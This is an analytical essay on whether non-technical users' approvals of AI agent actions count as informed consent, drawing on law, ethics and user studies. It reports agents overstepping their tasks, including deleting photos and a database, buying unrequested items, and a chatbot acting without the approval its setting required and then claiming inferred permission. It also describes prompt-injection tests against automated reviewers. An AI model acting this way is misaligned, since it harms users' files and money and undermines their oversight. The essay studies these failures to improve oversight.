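### Consent to the task

Perhaps the worker consented to something broader than the command. She understood the task and chose to trust the agent with it. Faden and Beauchamp say that a patient could even authorise a doctor to make all treatment decisions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. A shop manager, for example, may let staff refund up to $50 without asking.

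That paper defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action has to meet four conditions, which concern its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. Because software often can't be certain that an action meets them, the paper also gives a version with probabilities. An action *a* is inside the envelope if:

Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*))

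Here R(*a*) is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. An agent might need to be 90% sure before renaming a draft and 99.9% sure before emptying a folder. The agent has to ask when an action is at the edge of the envelope, and has to refrain or refer the matter to someone else when the action is outside it.

Giving an agent general permission to act within set limits is a sensible way to delegate, but it doesn't help much with approval prompts. If the agent asks only when an action may fall outside those limits, the general permission can't make up for the user's failure to understand the question.

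Users also don't seem to think that asking for a task means approving every action the agent takes to complete it. The students studied by Pochampally and colleagues rated their agreement that they preferred to approve important actions at an average of 4.60 out of 5. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked for. The worker's agent may have had permission to delete files anywhere on her computer, but she asked it to delete only temporary ones.

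*Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside a person's online accounts, sets stricter terms for consent. The user has to know which data the agent can see, how long its access lasts, what it may do and which actions need separate confirmation. The user must also be able to end the agent's authority without closing the account. Few people who click through a set-up screen could list all of that. A user needs less technical knowledge to give a broad authorisation than a narrow one, but still needs some understanding of its limits.

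### Acceptance of a risk

The worker may also have known that agents make mistakes and decided the time saved was worth the risk. People accept risks they don't fully understand whenever they board a plane, and an adult can surely do the same with her own files.

Dougherty borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut through the site and gets hurt. Responsibility depends on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to limit the danger and warned people, as well as on what the pedestrian was thinking. Dougherty concludes that if you have a duty to help someone decide, and she makes her choice *because* you failed in that duty, you can't use her choice to justify what you do to her.

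A company that warned the worker about mistaken deletions, kept backups and checked the path could fairly say that she accepted the remaining risk. A company that could easily have shown the folder's name but didn't has a weaker case. If she never reads approval prompts, though, a better one wouldn't have changed her answer, so she can't complain that she clicked Yes for lack of information. She could still complain that the company was negligent. It may be very hard to tell whether she would have read a better prompt.

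She also cannot accept risks on behalf of other people. The contracts may belong partly to clients who have never heard of the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern effects on such bystanders.

### The patient who doesn't know the technique

People consent to surgery without knowing how the surgeon will tie the stitches, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their consent void. Similarly, a user can consent to a command without knowing what the letters in `-rf` stand for, because consent doesn't require understanding the method.

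But the patient knows the intended effect and the main risks, and is unfamiliar only with the technique. The worker's prompt described the technique in full but left out the effect. A surgeon who showed a patient a list of instruments without saying which organ would be removed would not have obtained meaningful consent.

A surgeon knows which organ they are operating on, but when an agent proposes `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*`, it's possible that nobody knows what the folder contains. Patients can reasonably trust surgeons partly because surgeons answer for their mistakes. Lerner reports that Manson and O'Neill rest the whole relationship on "intelligently placed trust", which depends on a workable system of accountability. Surgeons can lose their licences, but agents have nothing to lose, and their makers may tell users that the users are responsible. Patients also typically have one conversation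 about one operation, while an agent's user may get dozens of requests in an afternoon.

Even for surgery, understanding matters less in the law of consent than in philosophers' accounts of it. Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement*, describes how the American Law Institute, a body that summarises US law, handled informed consent in its first statement of the rules on medical malpractice. The two sections on consent cover what doctors must disclose and causation, including whether the harm would have happened anyway.

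### A record that moves the blame

A cynic would say that the approval prompt exists to record that somebody said yes, not to obtain consent. Faden and Beauchamp recognise a second meaning of "informed consent" that fits this description, in which consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. They cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient hadn't. O'Neill adds that long, detailed forms reassure administrators because they protect against litigation.

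Records have legitimate uses, such as finding out afterwards what went wrong. Faden and Beauchamp consider one set of consent rules better than another if, other things being equal, it produces more real consents, rejects fewer real ones and accepts fewer that lack understanding. By that test, a prompt does badly if thousands of users click it with little understanding of what they are approving, even if every click is logged.

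*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human closest to a failure can take the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed, then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. A front-page headline blamed "human error". Plant managers had known about clogged filters for weeks but had not shut down the reactor.

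Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she argues that they made bad decisions because they had bad information, and that the people who designed the control room and ran the plant escaped much of the attention. The worker had even less to judge by than the operators, who were at least trained to read their instruments.

People have blamed different parties for accidents involving agents. Commentators faulted Davidov over the lost photos and Lemkin over the deleted database, but Replit also acknowledged its agent's mistake. Two cases are too few to show how often blame is unfair.

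Faden and Beauchamp say that a person who authorises an action takes some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, provided that the other party carries it out without negligence. In the case of the deleted contracts, the worker is responsible for what she could judge, such as running an agent on a folder she knew had no backup. The company is responsible for a prompt that hid the path, especially if its own tests had shown that users don't understand such prompts. Her employer shares the blame if it told her to approve commands without training her or giving her anyone to ask. If the prompt had read "This will delete 212 signed contracts" and she had still clicked Yes, most of the responsibility would be hers.

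### What the law requires

The law has no single test for approval given without understanding. It treats consent to the use of personal data separately from authority to act, though a click on an approval prompt can easily look like both.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. To be informed, the person should know at least who will control the data and what it will be used for. Requests for consent must use clear and plain language, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The organisation must be able to show that the person consented, but it doesn't have to test their understanding.

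Suppose the worker approves an agent's request to send a customer list to a marketing firm. Her approval permits the agent to send it, but she can't consent for the customers, so her employer still needs a legal basis for sharing their data. Conversely, a customer who agrees to receive a newsletter hasn't authorised any agent to do anything. Consent is also harder to withdraw when agents are involved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when a user withdraws it halfway through a task, a second agent may continue as before, and other services may already have stored the data.

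Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns oversight, not consent. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An approval prompt that its reviewer can't understand would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

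These duties don't apply yet. Legislators postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An agent that tidies folders probably won't count as high-risk.

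Agency law deals with authority to act. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the American definition, under which a principal agrees that another person may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with power to affect the principal's legal relations. They argue that courts shouldn't simply treat AI agents, which are software, as human agents, but that the old rules show which problems need solving.

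Under agency law, a human agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. An assistant told to throw out temporary papers has no authority to shred signed contracts, and is liable to his employer if he does. Software can't be held liable, so the user bears the loss unless she can recover it from the company that provides the software.

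The law gives outsiders more protection. If a principal's own conduct leads a supplier to reasonably believe that an agent is allowed to place an order, the order can bind the principal even if she never wanted it. Businesses may also have to honour promises made through their software. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was held liable after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. So if an agent orders 500 chairs because a worker misread a prompt, the furniture shop can probably hold her employer to the order, whether or not her approval counts as consent.

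Agency law comes closest to requiring understanding in ratification, where a principal approves an unauthorised act *after* it has happened. In the US, ratification generally doesn't bind a principal who lacked important facts and didn't realise it, but it can bind one who knew she lacked them and approved anyway. An approval prompt comes before the act, so the rule doesn't apply directly. If courts borrowed it, a user who trusted a false description would have a better case for not being bound than one who knew she couldn't read the command and still clicked Yes.

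## What can approval still protect against, and for whom?

The office worker who lost the contracts couldn't have predicted what `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*` would delete, but she knew she wanted to keep them. Approval can protect someone like her when the right answer depends on her own affairs, but she can only guess when it depends on code, access rights or a service's hidden settings.

### One payment, shown two ways

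Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay Rosa's Catering for Friday's lunch. The agent proposes this request to an invented payment service:

`POST /payments {"payee": "v_2291", "amount": 48000, "save_mandate": true}`

The service counts in cents, so the payment is $480, but she might read it as $48,000 and refuse. She can't tell who `v_2291` is, and she would probably overlook `save_mandate`, which lets the caterer charge the account again without asking.

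The same request could appear as "Pay Rosa's Catering $480 for invoice 118, and let Rosa's Catering take future payments from this account." She needs no technical knowledge to judge this version. Rosa's is the right caterer and $480 is the agreed price, but she never asked for future payments, so she refuses and tells the agent to leave that part out.

She still can't tell whether the account behind `v_2291` belongs to the caterer or to a fraudster who registered under the same name. The software can check that by comparing the account number with the one on earlier invoices. A sensible division of the work would look like this:

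| Question | Who can answer it | What the other has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right recipient? | The user | The system turns the identifier into a name and checks the account |
| Is this the right amount? | The user | The system shows it in dollars, beside the invoice |
| Did I want this at all? | The user | The system shows the original request beside the action |
| What will this code change? | The system, for instance by running it on a copy | The user says which files matter |
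| Who will gain access? | The system | The user says who should have it |
| What else will happen? | The system, if the service reveals it | The user says which effects are unwelcome |

The system should manage access rights because even revoking them can confuse users. *AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can reach, allows two permissions to cover the same part of a calendar. Removing one may change nothing because the other still applies, and the user has to keep track of such overlaps. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in mid-2026, they found no way in the app to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it when reopened.

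### Why 97% approval proves little

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate for prompts suggests that many people click by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review actions. If 30 of 1,000 proposed actions deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 30, while someone who refuses 30 at random stops about one of them. Both approve 97%, and telling them apart requires knowing which actions deserved refusal. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of poor review because every planted command was dangerous. Anthropic's earlier account of how it built auto mode put the approval rate at 93%. The rise to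 97% could mean that people became less careful or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

The 39% doesn't measure caution either. People may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and those who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with. But users can say whether a plan is what they want, and it is usually in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts. A user can correct "I'll archive last year's reports and delete the drafts" more easily than a shell command.

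Approving a plan only helps if the agent sticks to it. Davidov had agreed to something like a plan when he let Cowork delete temporary office files, but it deleted his family photos. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep their limits in place when an agent changes its plan.

Many Claude Code users had also chosen to let at least some shell commands run without approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission for shell commands. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts with a program like `python`. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. At some point, 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions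 started with the checks off.

Programmers can at least work out what a rule for `python` allows, but a salesperson who clicks "don't ask again" to get rid of a prompt probably can't.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people are bad at answering the same kind of question repeatedly, they might do better by deciding once, in plain language, before the agent starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with the 113 people without professional software backgrounds mentioned earlier. They supervised an agent as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass, were overreach.

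Yan compared three systems. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the 44 people in that group. In the third, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

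People who decided every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, those helped by the AI model blocked 54%, and the rule-writers blocked only 40%. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers' result was still significantly different from that of the people who decided every action, but not from that of the people helped by the model. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than everyone else, so people weren't assigned to the groups fully at random. Among the people recruited at the start, who included only 16 rule-writers, the gaps were slightly larger.

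Participants usually chose "ask me first" as their rule, so 199 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group still produced prompts. People approved two-thirds of those, while "do it automatically" rules let through only 15. The table shows how often people approved each action when a prompt appeared.

| Action nobody had asked for | Asked about everything | Asked after AI review | Asked because of their own rule |
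|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

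People probably avoided firm rules partly because such rules also block actions a task needs. "Never spend money" would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the $35 ride to the airport that the task required. The "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 necessary actions. But 23 of the 35 chose "ask me first" even for private information, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. They couldn't know in advance what the agent would try to read.

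It is harder to explain why they then said yes so often. Perhaps the people most opposed to an action had already written a "never" rule and so never saw the prompt. This can explain only a small part of the difference. If the rule-writers were just like the people who decided everything, and would have refused all 31 actions that their "never" rules blocked, they would have approved about 42% of the remaining prompts. They actually approved 67%.

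Perhaps the rule-writers had wanted to be asked, and felt the rule had served its purpose once the agent asked. Some may also have changed their minds. Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" later saw a prompt, and in 24 of those cases the person approved the action. The experiment didn't collect reasons, so it can't show whether they had reconsidered or stopped paying attention.

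Participants had nothing real at stake in the experiment and might guard their own bank records more closely. The rules also saved little time. They cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yan suggests deriving rules from users' decisions. After a user approves several messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to send future messages to that colleague without asking, while still asking about new recipients. This rule is narrow enough for a non-technical user to judge, but nobody appears to have tested whether people would write better rules this way.

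### Letting another model decide

The most widely used replacement for asking users for approval is automated review. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless someone had changed the setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, which many people who don't program use.

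The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier actions because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reviews what the first flagged. The quick check alone would needlessly block 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower one prevents most of those blocks, but raises the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

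Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions planted in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. That is fewer than one in 720, so the test could hardly show how much protection the reviewer added.

Automated review suits non-technical users in that they don't have to understand anything, and in the tester experiment it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. As described earlier, it typically fails by detecting a danger but misjudging what the user agreed to. Only the user could correct that mistake, but they may never learn that there was a decision to make.

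It can also be unclear which actions a user will get to review. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes acted without asking. When they asked why it had created an email draft without approval, it said that it had inferred permission from their request. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether. A draft does no harm, but a user would reasonably expect "Needs approval" to mean that the chatbot will always ask first.

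If the AI reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A programmer can then investigate, but a non-technical user has to decide on the kind of actions the reviewer has repeatedly blocked, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

### Predicting what the user would say

A system could also learn a person's preferences and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed about 200 Americans on which personal data an assistant should share with various tools, such as a travel site or a tax program. They combined a language model that read a person's earlier answers with a method that looks at what similar people chose, as shops do to make recommendations.

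The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the decisions. Accuracy fell to 66.9% when the system had no earlier answers from the person.

These figures are less impressive than they look. People chose to share in 69% of the decisions tested, so a program that always shared would have been more accurate than the version without any history. Wu and colleagues also tested only decisions where someone had answered "always share" or "never share", so the 85.1% leaves out the cases in which people hadn't made up their minds. On average, people gave firm answers to fewer than half of the requests and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again.

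The system did worst on decisions about payment details, where mistakes matter most. It predicted only 59.1% of them correctly, mostly because it withheld details that people were willing to share. It also did badly with people whose choices varied a lot, scoring 49% for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

Other studies suggest that new users are hard to predict in general. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, used the same survey to predict which data people would always share. They tested their model on 51 people it had never seen. Given one request that a person would always share and one that they wouldn't, it ranked the first higher about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, gave nine language models a person's background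 and stated attitudes to privacy, then had them predict that person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, usually with four or five possible answers. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, and people's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best guide to what they chose.

Even a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants who wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system trained on those answers would learn to overshare on their behalf. It could be reasonable to use prediction to spare a non-technical user repeated questions about music preferences, but not to decide whether to share passport or bank account details. All these studies concern sharing data, so they don't show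 whether anyone can predict which deletions or purchases a person would approve.

### Limiting the damage

Isolation does not require anyone to judge each action correctly. The agent works in a closed-off environment where it can reach only certain files and perhaps no network. If Davidov's agent had been able to reach only a folder of temporary files, he could not have lost his photos through a misunderstanding. This logic is the strongest evidence for isolation, but it depends on the barrier holding.

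Isolation's weakness is that useful work often requires access to things outside the isolated environment. Anthropic notes that somebody has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. An isolated agent can tidy a copy of a folder, but it can't email the auditor or pay the caterer. Non-technical users can easily understand "the agent can only see this folder", so isolation suits them well for work on files, if the product sets it up for them and makes access as easy to withdraw as to grant.

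If actions are recoverable, the agent can go ahead and any damage can be repaired afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that prompts the user only about actions the user can't exactly undo and leaves the rest to the product's other rules. But the gate only reads labels and doesn't make backups. If a tool is labelled "restorable" but nobody has set up the backup, the user gets no prompt from the gate and can't recover the lost file.

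*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that does carry out repairs. It records every tool the agent uses, and when something goes wrong, it searches for an action that makes up for each recorded step, such as cancelling a booking. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous because the lack of such an action may mean that the step can't be undone. For example, if an agent emailed 40 guests the wrong date, no tool could unsend the messages, so the system would treat them as needing no repair.

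A non-technical user benefits greatly from a working undo button, because it is much easier to notice that photos have disappeared than to predict it from a command. But the user has to notice in time, and a subtle change to a database may go unseen for weeks. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. The user would then not have to respond for the action to go ahead.

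### What only the user knows

The best case for keeping some approval prompts comes from the group in Yan's experiment that worked with an AI reviewer. The model passed ten actions on to people, including three that the task required: throwing away a promotional email, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking the ride to the airport. Blocking all ten would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have left the user without a ride. Asking gave people a chance to approve the required actions and reject the overreach.

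The same action can be right for one person and wrong for another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether automated reviewers can account for this. It presents each of 40 situations with four different accounts of what the user authorised. In one part of the test, which used 24 linked pairs, one model judged both halves correctly in only 4 pairs, while two others did so in 23 and 20.

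Even the best of these models can use only the information someone has given it. An old work timesheet may look like clutter to any reviewer, but its owner knows she needs it for a dispute over her pay. She may never have mentioned the dispute because she didn't expect the agent to touch the timesheet. An approval prompt that names the file gives her the chance to object.

People in the experiment approved much of the overreach even when the prompts described it plainly, which is a good reason not to rely on approval alone, especially against harm that would be serious even if it happened only once. But it doesn't show that the system should decide instead, because some participants presumably wanted the flight confirmed, and a prompt let them extend the task when a strict reviewer would have prevented it.

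People also want to keep the final say for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, covering 45 tasks from travel booking to emotional support. In their written answers, participants often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved, kept watch or made the final decision. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional tasks. The situations were imagined, and people who want authority wouldn't necessarily use it well. But the agent works with users' money and files, so their wishes count even when a classifier would make fewer mistakes.

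Approval protects other people less reliably. A user has little reason to think of the guests who will receive a cancellation or the customers whose details are in a spreadsheet, and those people can't reject the action themselves. Some limits should therefore not depend on one user's approval. In auto mode, for example, the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

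Finally, neither the user nor an automated reviewer can be trusted to judge some actions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. This is good advice for an engineer who can read the change, but somebody who has built an online shop by describing it to an agent can't follow it, because they don't understand the commands they would be reviewing. They would be better protected by a tested backup, an agent that can't reach the live database, or a colleague who can read the change before it runs.
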